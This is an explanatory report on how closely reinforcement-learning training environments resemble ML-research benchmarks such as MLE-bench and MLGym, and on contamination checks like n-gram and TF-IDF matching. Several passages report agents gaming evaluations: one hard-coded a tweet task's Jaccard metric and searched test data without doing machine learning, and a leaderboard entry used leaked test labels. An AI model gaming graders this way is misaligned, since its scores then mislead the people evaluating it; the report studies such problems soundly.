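# Measuring how closely reinforcement-learning training environments resemble ML research evaluation tasks

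## What are training environments and ML research evaluation tasks, and why compare them?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by running commands, reading the output and deciding what to do next. Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives scores, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The model practises in a training environment, which consists of a task, files and tools to work with, and a grader that turns the result into a reward.

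Developers and outside researchers also want to know how well agents can do machine learning (ML) research, partly because an agent that can improve AI systems could speed up AI progress. They measure this with benchmarks, collections of evaluation tasks such as "train the best classifier you can on this dataset within a day". Like a training environment, an evaluation task comes with files, tools and a grader. The two can be very similar, and the more similar they are, the harder it is to interpret a good score.

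### How an agent learns from an environment

In a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain outline the training process, drawing on interviews with 18 people at environment start-ups and AI labs. Training software gives the model a prompt and a set of possible actions, such as running code or searching documents. The model makes an attempt, and a grader scores it. The grader is usually a program, such as a set of automatic checks on code, or a second language model with a scoring guide. The software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make successful strategies more likely.

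Algorithms such as GRPO have the model try the same task many times and favour the tries that did better than the others. If every try passes, or every try fails, the model learns nothing from that task. Several of the people whom Barber and Denain interviewed therefore wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2 or 3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 tries, and a task might go out of use once the pass rate reaches about 70%. Benchmark designers also want tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard, since a test on which every model gets zero or full marks cannot rank them. So some resemblance between environments and benchmark items would probably arise even if nobody were trying to raise a benchmark score.

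The industry has no settled definition of "environment". Some people use the word only for the simulated computer and its tools, which may host hundreds of tasks, while others use it for one container with one task inside. The wider sense, which includes the task and the grader, is better for comparisons with benchmarks because a benchmark item also has those parts.

### The parts of a task

Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026), in *ML-AutoResearch*, describe a system that generates ML research tasks automatically, and they write a task as a tuple of four parts, $T = (q, d, \mathcal{C}, \mathcal{V})$. A house-price task from Nathani, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *MLGym*, makes the letters concrete:

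- $q$ is the written specification: predict house prices from the features of each house.
- $d$ describes the dataset, in this case one from Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions.
- $\mathcal{C}$ is the starter and helper code, including a baseline to improve on. The house-price baseline is ridge regression, a simple linear model, with very little work on the input features.
- $\mathcal{V}$ is the evaluation procedure, or grader. It maps any submission to a number, which for house prices reflects standard measures of prediction error.

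Outside the tuple stand the harness and the budget. The harness is the software around the model that lets it run commands, edit files and submit results. The budget may be a number of hours or, in the notation of Cai and colleagues, at most $H$ rounds. In round $t$ the agent sees a context $o_t$ (file contents, command output, feedback from the evaluator) and produces some reasoning $h_t$ and an action $a_t$. The full record of an attempt is its trajectory, $\tau$. An agent may submit more than once, and its result is the best submission it made:

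$$s^*(\tau, T) = \max_{a_t \in \tau:\ \text{submission}} \mathcal{V}(a_t)$$

Comparing an environment with an evaluation task requires looking at the harness as well as the instructions, because the harness can change a model's score tenfold. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o on the same 75 Kaggle competitions with three different harnesses. GPT-4o won a medal in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, which was built for Kaggle competitions, compared with 4.4% with OpenHands and 0.8% with MLAB, which are both general-purpose harnesses.

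Feedback during the attempt differs too. In MLGym, an agent can request its current test-set score any number of times. The original MLE-bench lets an agent check whether its submission is valid but gives no score. An agent that had learned to improve its score through repeated test-set feedback could not do so in MLE-bench, even if $q$, $d$, $\mathcal{C}$ and $\mathcal{V}$ were the same.

### The main evaluations and how they score agents

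Four well-known evaluations of ML research skill date from 2024 and 2025. Some remain in use, though not always in their original form.

**MLE-bench** tests agents on 75 Kaggle competitions. Chan and colleagues started with 5,673 completed competitions, excluded the community-run ones, and selected the 75 by hand from the remaining 586. Each comes with its description, a dataset, grading code and a snapshot of the human leaderboard. Kaggle often keeps its test data private, in which case the team split a new test set from the public training data. An agent has 24 hours and one GPU to produce a file of predictions, which is scored against Kaggle's medal thresholds. A bronze medal requires a place in the top 10% in a competition with a thousand or more teams, and in the top 40% in one with fewer than 250. The main metric is the share of attempts that win any medal. The best result in 2024 was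 16.9%, from OpenAI's o1-preview.

By February 2026, the top entry on the leaderboard in OpenAI's *MLE-bench* repository had scored 77.8%. That entry is marked for known leakage because its submitters reported that their agent used leaked test labels. In one competition, about requests for free pizza, a data field reveals the answer. The best entries without the mark scored 61.3%. OpenAI plans to fix the leaks, then archive and replace the leaderboard. Submissions were on hold as of May 2026, according to one would-be entrant, warlockee (2026).

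OpenAI now uses a newer version of the benchmark, MLE-Bench Revised. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published in July, introduced it, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used it again in September. It has 72 problems, which combine the most informative of the old competitions with new ones from 2025 and 2026. Agents get up to three submissions with a test-set score. Instead of awarding medals, OpenAI produces a set of strong solutions with a harness that uses extra computation, then gives each ordinary solution its percentile rank among them. A medal rate from 2024 and a percentile from 2026 are different quantities, so comparing them can't show whether agents improved.

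The change of scoring also affects what a study of training can detect. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, re-scored released runs of eight agent benchmarks and found that pass/fail grading hides real differences. On ALE-Bench, whose tasks yield a contest score, the top ten agents can be told apart by that score but tie when the pass mark is the median human's score. In a re-run of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, models that tied on pass/fail differed more than tenfold on the quantity that the tests discard. Medals also depend on cut-offs, so practice on similar tasks could improve an agent's predictions considerably without winning it another medal, while a slight improvement from just below a threshold could win it several.

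**MLGym** is a benchmark from researchers at Meta and several universities. It has 13 tasks in areas that include data science, game theory, computer vision, language and reinforcement learning. In most of them, the agent starts from a working baseline and tries to beat it. Each task has its own metric, so Nathani and colleagues combine the results into a single score, AUP, which Cai and colleagues still report in 2026. MLGym is also a training framework. It follows the Gym interface, a standard way to connect an environment to a reinforcement learning algorithm, so researchers can use it to train agents on more tasks of the same format.

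The evaluation organisation METR built **RE-Bench** (Wijk, Lin and colleagues) to compare AI agents with human experts. Its seven handmade tasks include speeding up a kernel (a low-level GPU routine), running a scaling-law experiment and fine-tuning GPT-2 to answer questions. Each task comes with a starting solution, a machine with one to six H100 GPUs and a way to score progress. The human results come from 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. The best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the humans when both had two hours, but half as high when both had 32 hours spread over several attempts.

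In **PaperBench**, the task is to replicate published ML papers. OpenAI listed a ten-item version in its December 2025 card for the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex, alongside a 30-item version of MLE-bench. The self-improvement tests in its July and September 2026 cards do not include PaperBench. They include MLE-Bench Revised and newer tasks, such as finding bugs that had taken up hours or days of OpenAI researchers' time.

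### One form, two uses

Barber and Denain describe a software engineering environment that can consist of a snapshot of a code repository with some failing tests, an operating system and tools for working on it, and a grader that reruns the tests after the agent's changes. They liken it to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs whose items also fit this description. Customers buy such products for both training and benchmarking. One start-up employee estimated that demand for training was ten to twenty times the demand for benchmarking.

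ML research has its own case. Prime Intellect, a company that pays bounties for new environments, has included on its list environments based on prominent benchmarks, as well as "nanoGPT speedrunning", the sport of training a small language model as fast as possible. OpenAI uses a task of that type as an evaluation. The agent gets one H100 GPU and must reach a target score in the shortest training time, and its reward is the fraction of the baseline time it saves:

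$$\text{reward} = \text{clamp}\left(\frac{t_{\text{baseline}} - t_{\text{trial}}}{t_{\text{baseline}}},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

The best human solution scores 72.38% on this scale. The formula would work unchanged as a training reward. The two tasks' shared form doesn't show whether any lab has trained on one before testing on the other.

Training environments and evaluation tasks can also both come from Kaggle. MLE-bench uses 75 of Kaggle's thousands of competitions. Many of the others are unsuitable, but anyone can turn the usable ones into training environments with the same kind of description, prediction file and metric.

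### What a higher score might mean

Suppose an agent trains on a batch of new environments and then does better on MLE-bench. The agent may have become better at ML research, so that it would also do better on problems unlike those in its training. It may have become familiar with the format and learned to look for the sample submission, leave time for a final training run, and keep going until the 24 hours are up. Or it may have practised the same tasks. For example, one of the 75 competitions is to identify dog breeds from photographs, and the agent may have trained on that task, perhaps with the same photographs under a different description. All of these raise the score, and they can occur together.

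Familiarity with the task format could raise a model's score considerably. In the 2024 tests by Chan and colleagues, GPT-4o made a valid submission in only 54.9% of attempts with the best of three harnesses, and agents in the other two often stopped early, sometimes within minutes. A model could therefore have improved just by learning to submit a valid file and use the available time. Managing a long run is part of research, so these habits might count as research skill, but they don't include finding better methods.

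Cai and colleagues' results show how hard it is to separate these explanations. Their system produced 555 working tasks. They had GPT-5 attempt the tasks, kept its better trajectories, and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate them, rather than using reinforcement learning. Scores on MLGym rose by 5.7% for the 4-billion-parameter model, 9.1% for the 8-billion and 5.9% for the 14-billion. But the training tasks run inside MLGym and follow its format, so some of the gain could come from learning how MLGym works. Removing every near-duplicate from the training tasks would not rule that out, because the remaining tasks would still share MLGym's format.

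Better evidence comes from MLAgentBench, an older set of ML tasks used as a control benchmark (a second test of the same skill). The 14-billion-parameter model's score there rose from 0.126 to 0.420, which makes it unlikely that the models learned only the peculiarities of MLGym. The gain is weaker evidence of general research skill, because MLAgentBench tasks also involve improving a baseline within a fixed budget, and scores varied widely across the three evaluation seeds (the 0.420 had a standard deviation of 0.193).

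A similarity measure is meant to help show whether a gain on the evaluation tasks came from practice on near-duplicates. That explanation is less likely if the training tasks resemble the evaluation tasks only in format. If some also match in data and objective, it becomes plausible, and the natural next step is to check whether scores rose mostly on the matching evaluation tasks.

The similarity between two tasks can be measured before any model is trained, whereas contamination depends on how training material affects a benchmark score. Chan and colleagues adopt Dekoninck and colleagues' definition of contamination as artificially inflated benchmark performance that does not generalise. Training material contaminates a benchmark if it has that effect, and a close match in wording is neither necessary nor sufficient. A differently worded task can teach the same solution, and so can material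 that isn't a task, such as a forum post in which a competition's winner explains the approach.

Prior exposure to a benchmark's material may not visibly inflate scores. The MLE-bench competitions and many of their solutions were public long before the benchmark existed, and Chan and colleagues checked for inflation in two ways. First, they estimated how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each competition from the probability it gave to the text of the competition page and popular discussion posts. They found no correlation between this familiarity and GPT-4o's score. Second, they rewrote all 75 competition descriptions to hide where they came from. The medal rate was 8.5% with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the rewritten ones.

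That result concerns a 2024 model and text it may have read, so it provides little evidence about the effects of reinforcement learning practice. An agent that has repeatedly solved a task for reward may have learned which methods work on that data, and it could still use that knowledge if the task were described differently.

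## In what respects can an environment resemble an evaluation task?

An environment can resemble an evaluation task in five respects: dataset, task template, grader, tooling and problem genre. It helps to compare these separately. For example, an environment that uses the same photographs as the evaluation task with different instructions lets an agent practise on the test data, while one that uses the same instructions with different photographs does not.

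### The five respects

The dataset is the most specific thing that two tasks can share. In one MLE-bench competition, the task is to write a program that spots cacti in aerial photographs. An environment made from the same Kaggle competition would contain the same photographs, and perhaps the test labels too. When Chan and colleagues split a test set from Kaggle's public training data, they usually took a tenth of it. Anyone who downloads the original training file gets those rows with their labels. If an environment builder holds out a different random tenth, about nine-tenths of MLE-bench's test rows will be in the environment's training data.

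A task template is a fixed pattern of instructions, files (including any starter code) and required outputs. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) lists what Kaggle competitions have in common: a description, datasets, a metric, a compute environment and a submission format. MLE-bench also fixes the file names, so every agent reads `description.md` and must save its predictions in `submission.csv`. An agent can learn this routine on a sales forecasting task and reuse it on a task that involves whale recordings.

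An environment's grader can resemble the evaluation's grader closely or loosely. The environment builder can run the benchmark's own script, copy it with small changes, or write a new script for the same metric. Even a shared metric can matter, because an agent can learn a strategy that depends on it. For example, one Kaggle competition asks for the phrase in a tweet that carries its sentiment, and scores answers by Jaccard similarity, the number of words that the answer and the correct phrase share, divided by the number that appear in either. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Yang, He-Yueya and Liang, 2025) describes an agent that learned to skip machine learning on this task. It coded the Jaccard formula into its program and searched the test tweets for the best phrase. That strategy could carry over to another phrase-extraction task with the same metric,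 but not to one that measures classification accuracy.

An environment can resemble an evaluation task in its tooling, meaning the harness and the commands it offers. *MLE-Dojo* (Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) gives agents five basic actions for working on 200 Kaggle tasks. The `validate_code` action quickly checks for errors. The `execute_code` action runs the whole program and returns a score, which no command in the original MLE-bench does.

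The problem genre is the broad kind of task, such as image classification or text classification. Chan and colleagues sorted their 75 competitions into 15 such categories. Two Kaggle competitions on plant disease, from 2020 and 2021, share a genre and even a subject, but the second has about twenty times as much data and they use different metrics.

### Why they vary separately

Two tasks can match in four respects and differ in the fifth, whichever one it is:

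- **Tooling:** the same MLE-bench competition, run once in AIDE and once in OpenHands.
- **Grader:** the same competition and files, with medals as the result in one case and a percentile in the other.
- **Template:** the same data and metric, presented first as a Kaggle competition and then as a code repository with a faulty training script to repair.
- **Dataset:** a new set of photographs in place of the old one.
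- **Genre:** the same scanned pages and the same script for measuring average error, where one task is to remove the stains and the other is to estimate how much of each page they cover.

In practice, an environment that matches an evaluation task in one respect tends to match it in the others, because builders who want ML tasks often take all five features from Kaggle. The number of matches is still a poor summary of resemblance, because it matters which respects match. An environment that differs only in tooling matches in four respects and lets the agent practise on the evaluation task itself, while one that differs only in dataset also matches in four but gives it practice on another task of the same kind. A rise in evaluation score is much weaker evidence in the first case that the agent will do better on new tasks.

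### SandMLE: new data in an old format

The clearest published example of a partial match is Meta's SandMLE, described in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Reinforcement learning on Kaggle-style tasks is slow because every attempt involves training models on large datasets, so SandMLE generates small imitations of such tasks. It starts from 60 seed tasks in MLE-bench's medium, hard and development groups, which contain 38, 15 and 7 competitions, so the seeds appear to be all of them. The test was MLE-bench Lite, the benchmark's 22 easiest competitions.

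Language models in four roles turn each seed into new tasks:

1. A "Data Strategist" reduces the seed to a "Task DNA", a description of its structure with the subject removed. A passenger's age, for instance, becomes a positive, right-skewed continuous variable. The Strategist then picks a new domain, adds difficulties such as blur or noise, and invents a hidden rule, $l = f(z) + \epsilon$, that links the features $z$ to the label $l$ with some noise $\epsilon$.
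2. An "ML Developer" writes a program that creates 50 to 200 examples, labels them by the rule, and runs simple baseline methods to set median, bronze, silver and gold thresholds.
3. An "MLOps Engineer" writes the grader.
4. A "Technical Writer" adapts the seed's description to the new task.

One seed was a competition to identify animal species in wildlife-camera images, with 23 classes, some very rare. SandMLE turned it into a task about road damage seen from a moving vehicle. The program generated 147 artificial road images, added cracks and potholes, and blurred later frames more than earlier ones.

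The system began with 1,200 task specifications. After it had discarded those with broken code or thresholds in the wrong order, 912 remained: 848 for training and 64 for validation. The seeds averaged about 4 million samples each, so the new tasks ran much faster. Average execution time fell from 196 seconds to 14. Zhou and colleagues then trained Qwen3 models with GRPO, using this reward:

$$r = 0.1\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.3\,I_{\text{valid}} + 0.1\,I_{\text{median}} + 0.2\,I_{\text{bronze}} + 0.2\,I_{\text{silver}} + 0.1\,I_{\text{gold}}$$

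Here $r_{\text{format}}$ is the share of steps in the required format, and each $I$ is 1 if the submission meets the corresponding standard and 0 otherwise. A valid submission below the median earns up to 0.4, and one at silver level earns up to 0.9.

How close are these tasks to MLE-bench Lite?

**The datasets do not match.** A program generated all the training data, and no Lite competition was used as a seed. Some seeds are closely related to Lite tasks, however. For example, both groups include a competition from the Jigsaw series on toxic online comments. The change of domain should remove most of that connection.

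The **template** matches very closely. The Technical Writer is instructed to keep the structure and tone of the seed's description, and the files include the usual `train.csv`, `test.csv` and `sample_submission.csv`.

**The grader partly matches.** The grading scripts are new, but the system is meant to keep each seed's metric. The wildlife and road-damage tasks both use the macro F-score, which gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. The medal names are the same, but their thresholds come from baseline programs rather than human competitors.

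**Tooling** matched closely in the main test. Training and testing both used ReAct, a simple harness in which the model alternates between reasoning and running code. The harness prompt gives the cactus competition, a Lite task, as its example of a competition ID. The name alone gives the agent little useful information, but a search for benchmark names would flag it. The prompt also offers a tool that scores submissions. If that tool worked during the Lite runs, agents had feedback that the original benchmark doesn't provide. The time limits differed greatly, with 90 seconds per code run in training and four hours in testing.

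The training tasks broadly match Lite in genre. Just over half are classification tasks, and nearly half use images. Lite also has many image classification tasks.

### What SandMLE's results show

Zhou and colleagues compared SandMLE with imitation training, in which the models learned to copy Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts at the 60 original seeds. They report percentages of 22 competitions, which convert to these numbers of medals:

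| Qwen3 model | Original | Imitation on seeds | SandMLE | Imitation, then SandMLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 14 billion | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 30 billion | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

(For the 30-billion model after imitation, the paper's text gives a rate equal to three medals and its results table gives five. The improvement in the abstract fits five.)

The abstract reports relative improvements over imitation of 20.3% to 66.9%, which amount to medals in one or two more competitions. Every rate is a whole number of competitions out of 22, which suggests a single attempt at each, so luck could account for much of the difference. Medals can also rank methods differently from other measures. In *MLE-World* (2026), a study of predicting the results of ML experiments, the plain AIDE harness won gold twice as often as a method called Fusion on the study's MLE-bench tasks,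 but Fusion made more valid submissions and had a mean percentile 10.4 points higher. SandMLE's models also perform far below the best systems. According to *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026), an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 won medals in 17 of the 22 competitions.

The imitation baseline's training tasks were in one way closer to the test, since they were real MLE-bench competitions with their original data and descriptions. Training on them earned the two smaller models no extra medals. This doesn't show that resemblance is useless, because the baseline also had 60 tasks rather than 848 and learned by copying rather than by trial and error. Either difference could explain the result.

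SandMLE's gains cannot come from practice on Lite's data, but they could still come from familiarity with the template or the tools. Zhou and colleagues tested whether familiar tools explained the gains by running the models in two other harnesses, AIDE and AIRA. SandMLE training raised the 14-billion-parameter model's count from six medals to seven in AIDE and from two to five in AIRA. The 30-billion-parameter model stayed at three in AIDE and rose from four to six in AIRA. Medal counts rose in three of the four comparisons, so the benefit doesn't depend entirely on the ReAct harness.

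They also tested the models on 62 competitions from MLE-Dojo, where the score, HumanRank, is roughly the percentage of human competitors that a submission beats. In MLE-Dojo's own harness, the 30-billion model's score rose from 29.1 to 38.6, and it produced valid submissions in 52 competitions instead of 44. If failures count as zero and the extra valid submissions were of average quality, they account for more than half of the gain. In AIDE, the 30-billion model gained only 2.7 points and the 14-billion model only 0.1. Imitation training did much worse in MLE-Dojo's harness, where the 30-billion model made only 11 valid submissions. This is strong evidence that tooling can matter by itself.

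MLE-Dojo is of limited use as a control benchmark because its tasks also come from Kaggle, follow nearly the same template, and include many of MLE-bench's medium and hard competitions. Zhou and colleagues call their 62 tasks "additional" but do not list them, so readers cannot check whether any were used as seeds.

### Training on the benchmark itself

At the other extreme, the training task and the evaluation task are the same. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, separately on each of 12 MLE-bench tasks until its reward stopped rising. The reward for a valid submission was its test-set score from MLE-bench's own grader. They chose tasks on which the untrained model could produce at least one valid solution in 128 tries.

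After training, the small model generated 128 solutions per task, and the best of them beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet running in AIDE by an average of 22%. On a leaf classification task, for example, the small model's error was 0.124, compared with 0.436 for Claude. The comparison favours the trained model because its best solution was selected by test score, while AIDE had to choose without seeing that score.

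Training and testing on the same tasks is a reasonable way to find a good solution to a known problem, which was the purpose of Yang and colleagues' experiment. It doesn't measure skill on unseen tasks, and they leave generalisation to future work. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) also reports training Qwen3.5-4B on MLE-bench tasks, with the position on the human leaderboard as the reward for seven of them. Anyone who compares such results with ordinary MLE-bench scores needs to know that the training and test tasks were identical.

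### MLE-Dojo's split

MLE-Dojo has 150 competitions for training and a separate 50 for evaluation. Qiang and colleagues took 68 of these 200 from MLE-bench. Matched by name, 38 of the 68 are in the training set and 30 are in the evaluation set. An agent trained on all 150 and then tested on the full MLE-bench would therefore have practised on just over half of the benchmark. Judging by name, the same agent would not have trained on any of the 22 competitions in MLE-bench Lite, because 21 are in MLE-Dojo's evaluation set and the other is in neither set.

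Comparing task names can miss environments that share a dataset with an evaluation task. The evaluation set contains `lmsys-chatbot-arena`, in which the task is to predict which of two chatbot answers people will prefer, and the training set contains `llm-classification-finetuning`. In MLE-Dojo's catalogue, both have 184.19 MB of data, the same subject tags and the same metric. They almost certainly use the same dataset, even though Qiang and colleagues removed duplicate entries when they combined their sources.

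The first of these competitions is also in MLE-bench, so the problem is not limited to MLE-Dojo. *MLExpert* (2026) describes a model trained partly on solutions to MLE-Dojo tasks, excluding tasks that overlap with MLE-bench. This exclusion is sensible, but a developer who matched tasks by name alone would miss the chatbot data. That data would not have affected MLExpert's main results, which are on Lite.

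The cases compare as follows:

| Training and evaluation tasks | Dataset | Template | Grader | Tooling | Genre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SandMLE and MLE-bench Lite | Different | Nearly the same | New scripts, similar metrics and medals | Same in the main test | Mostly the same |
| MLE-Dojo training set and its evaluation set | Different, with at least one likely duplicate | Same | Shared framework, metric varies by task | Same | Mostly the same |
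| MLE-Dojo training set and MLE-bench | 38 shared competitions | Nearly the same | Same metrics on shared tasks, but leaderboard position instead of medals | Different | Mostly the same |
| Yang and colleagues' training and test tasks | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |

### Comparison with the four levels of contamination

An existing classification divides contamination into four levels. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *DCR*, adopt it from an earlier survey and explain it by analogy with a student preparing for an exam:

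1. **Semantic:** the student sees the questions in different words.
2. **Information:** the student learns something about the exam, such as which chapter it covers.
3. **Data:** the student sees the actual questions.
4. **Label:** the student sees the questions and the answers.

These levels were meant for text that a language model reads before a test, and they only partly fit environments. The semantic level is too broad because its formal definition covers anything "semantically equivalent or closely related" to the benchmark. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues used general news articles as semantic contamination for a fake-news test. SandMLE's road-damage task and a reworded copy of a Lite competition could therefore both count as semantic contamination, although only the copy lets an agent practise the test.

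Resemblance at the data level is also less meaningful for Kaggle-style tasks than for exams, where seeing the questions early is a clear advantage. An MLE-bench agent always receives the unlabelled test examples because it has to make predictions for them.

A dataset shared between an environment and an evaluation task may matter even when the test rows differ. In *DCR*, Xu and colleagues added contaminated text to the training of several language models and measured the effect. On SST-2, a benchmark for judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, one small model's accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with semantic contamination, to 41% with information about the benchmark, and to 95% with either data-level or label-level contamination. According to the paper's appendix, the data-level text came from SST-2's labelled training set and the label-level text from its test set, so practice on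 other examples from the same dataset helped this model as much as seeing the test answers. The result is only a hint about agents that write programs to train other models, because that task is very different from learning to label sentences.

The four levels do not cover graders, tools or harnesses. An agent that has learned to exploit a metric, or to work well in one harness, may score higher without having seen any of the benchmark's questions or answers. The levels also leave out what an agent can learn from rewards. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the small model did not need to read the test labels. The reward for each valid submission depended on how well its predictions matched those labels, so training favoured the programs whose predictions matched best.

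## What does matching the words of two tasks reveal?

The fastest way to compare an environment with an evaluation task is to count the words and phrases their instructions share. A computer can do this for millions of pairs, and most published checks for contamination work this way. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) surveys the checks that seven AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, disclosed with their models. Every method the developers name matches wording rather than meaning.

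Word matching finds copies well but is poor at recognising reworded tasks, which is a serious weakness now that language models write so many environments.

### Three measures of shared wording

An **n-gram** is a run of n consecutive words, or of tokens, the units into which software splits a text. The usual test flags a training task if it shares even one long n-gram, often a 13-gram, with an evaluation task. A graded version gives the fraction of the evaluation task's n-grams that also occur in the training task:

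$$\text{overlap}_n = \frac{|G_n(\text{training}) \cap G_n(\text{evaluation})|}{|G_n(\text{evaluation})|}$$

Here $G_n(x)$ is the set of n-grams in text $x$. **Jaccard similarity** divides by the number of elements found in either text instead:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The sets $A$ and $B$ can contain single words or longer n-grams. Take an evaluation task and two possible training tasks:

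- **Evaluation task:** "Predict the breed of the dog in each test photo."
- **The same task, reworded:** "For each test picture, name the kind of dog it shows."
- **A different task:** "Predict the price of the house in each test photo."

The evaluation task has 9 different words and the reworded version has 11. They share five ("the", "of", "dog", "each" and "test"), so there are 9 + 11 − 5 = 15 words in the union, and the Jaccard similarity is 5/15, or 0.33. The evaluation task also has 9 two-word phrases and the reworded version has 10, but the only one they share is "each test". The n-gram overlap is therefore 1/9 and the Jaccard similarity is 1/18. The same arithmetic for the house-price task gives much higher figures:

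| Compared with the evaluation task | Jaccard, single words | Overlap, two-word phrases | Jaccard, two-word phrases | Jaccard, three-word phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, reworded | 5/15 = 0.33 | 1/9 = 0.11 | 1/18 = 0.06 | 0/17 = 0 |
| Different task | 7/11 = 0.64 | 5/9 = 0.56 | 5/13 = 0.38 | 2/14 = 0.14 |

Every measure ranks the wrong task as the closer match. A 13-gram test would miss even an exact copy because these descriptions have fewer than 13 words.

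**TF-IDF cosine similarity** reduces the influence of common words. TF-IDF stands for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". In a simple version, the weight of word $w$ in text $x$ is

$$v_x(w) = (\text{number of times } w \text{ occurs in } x) \times \log\frac{N}{N_w}$$

where $N$ is the number of texts in the collection and $N_w$ is the number that contain $w$. A word that occurs in every text gets a weight of zero. Each text becomes a list of weights, and the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

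$$S(A,B) = \frac{\sum_w v_A(w)\,v_B(w)}{\sqrt{\sum_w v_A(w)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_w v_B(w)^2}}$$

In a large collection of image tasks, "each", "test" and "photo" would count for little, so the house-price task would lose most of its apparent similarity. "Dog" would count for more. But "breed" and "kind" would still count as unrelated, as would "photo" and "picture".

### How researchers have screened agent environments

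The clearest published checks for shared wording cover terminal (command-line) tasks rather than ML research. *TMAX* (Ivison, Yin et al., 2026) released 13,565 terminal environments written by Gemini 3 Pro. It flagged a task if any 13 consecutive tokens in its description also appeared in Terminal-Bench 2.0 or its easier relative, TB-Lite. None of *TMAX*'s own tasks matched.

Ivison and colleagues ran the same test on six other datasets. Only TerminalTraj had any matches, with 0.5% of its tasks overlapping Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 0.2% overlapping TB-Lite. The other five scored zero, including both datasets built for terminal work and SWE-Smith, a collection of bug-fixing tasks aimed at a different benchmark, SWE-bench. The test can therefore find copied tasks, but it can't rank datasets without them by how closely they resemble a benchmark.

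In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared 1,535 terminal training tasks with 3,251 evaluation instances, or about 5 million pairs. The evaluation instances came from 12 benchmark groups, including three versions of Terminal-Bench, customer-service tasks and maths problems. No pair shared a sequence of 13 tokens. The highest Jaccard similarity between sets of 5-grams was 0.006, and the highest TF-IDF cosine similarity was 0.083. A separate search that preserved mathematical symbols found 405 pairs with a shared 8-gram, but such short matches can come from common formulas.

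For each benchmark group, Zou and colleagues then selected the pairs that ranked highest on these measures. A language model read the resulting 190 pairs in full and judged none of them contaminated.

This second stage improves on word matching alone, but word matching still decided which pairs the model read. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, the model read 19 of 136,615 possible pairs, so a thoroughly reworded copy of an evaluation task could have ranked too low to be included. Zou and colleagues did warn the model in its instructions that a task may be a systematic rewrite even if it shares no long n-gram with the original.

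*Meta-Task* (2026) reports a similar result for about 15,000 generated terminal tasks. Their n-gram overlap with Terminal-Bench was essentially zero, and the closest pairs shared only generic technical terms.

### What counts as a high figure?

A Jaccard similarity of 0.2 is hard to interpret by itself, because it would be low for single words in the dog example but high for three-word phrases. The score also depends on the relative lengths of the texts. If a training prompt with 1,000 different phrases contains all 100 different phrases in an evaluation task, their Jaccard similarity is only 0.1, although the n-gram overlap is 1. Averages can also hide copies, since one exact copy among 10,000 otherwise unrelated tasks produces an average of 0.0001.

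Small similarity scores can be misleading. Zou and colleagues found that the highest 5-gram similarity between their terminal tasks and Terminal-Bench 2.0 was 0.003, while for AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition maths problems, it was 0.004. The terminal tasks surely don't resemble maths problems more than they resemble other terminal tasks, so differences this small probably come from stray phrases and the lengths of the texts.

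Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, provide a better way to interpret such figures. They built 1,170 environments in seven fields, including AI research, data engineering and security, to target the computing and maths tasks of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. They also tested their models on several versions of Terminal-Bench.

No training environment shared a 13-gram, or even an 8-gram, with any evaluation task. The only matches were five-word phrases such as "not modify files under input". The same code found 156 shared 13-grams when run on two sets of Terminal-Bench tasks, which confirmed that it could detect overlap.

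Next they used sets of single words to find each evaluation task's nearest neighbour, the environment whose prompt had the highest Jaccard similarity to it. They then ran the same code to compare each evaluation task with the other tasks in its benchmark. This second comparison shows how much vocabulary different tasks of the same kind normally share.

| Evaluation tasks (computing and maths only) | Similarity to nearest environment: median / highest | Similarity to nearest task in same benchmark: median / highest |
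|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam, 18 tasks | 0.22 / 0.38 | 0.28 / 0.34 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0, 22 tasks | 0.14 / 0.18 | 0.24 / 0.37 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, 18 tasks | 0.14 / 0.18 | 0.25 / 0.37 |

Word matching gives no sign that any of the environments is unusually close to Terminal-Bench. Even the closest had a similarity of only 0.18, compared with about 0.24 between a typical Terminal-Bench task and another task in the same benchmark. The last column gives this within-benchmark similarity as a baseline for judging whether 0.18 is high.

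The result for Agents' Last Exam is less clear. The median similarity is again lower for the environments, but their highest value, 0.38, is above any within the benchmark. At least one evaluation task is therefore closer in wording to a training environment than to any other evaluation task. This is unsurprising for environments designed to cover the same fields, and it doesn't show that the two tasks are duplicates, but somebody should read both.

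The comparison is also uneven because a search through 1,170 environments has many more chances to find a high score than a search through the 17 other tasks from Agents' Last Exam. This makes the low Terminal-Bench figures more reassuring and the 0.38 less worrying.

*Agent-R²* (2026) compares the office documents behind a set of training tasks with GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. The documents' 5-gram Jaccard similarity to their nearest match in GDPval averaged 0.005 and never exceeded 0.125. For comparison, two issues of the same US Treasury Bulletin scored 0.36.

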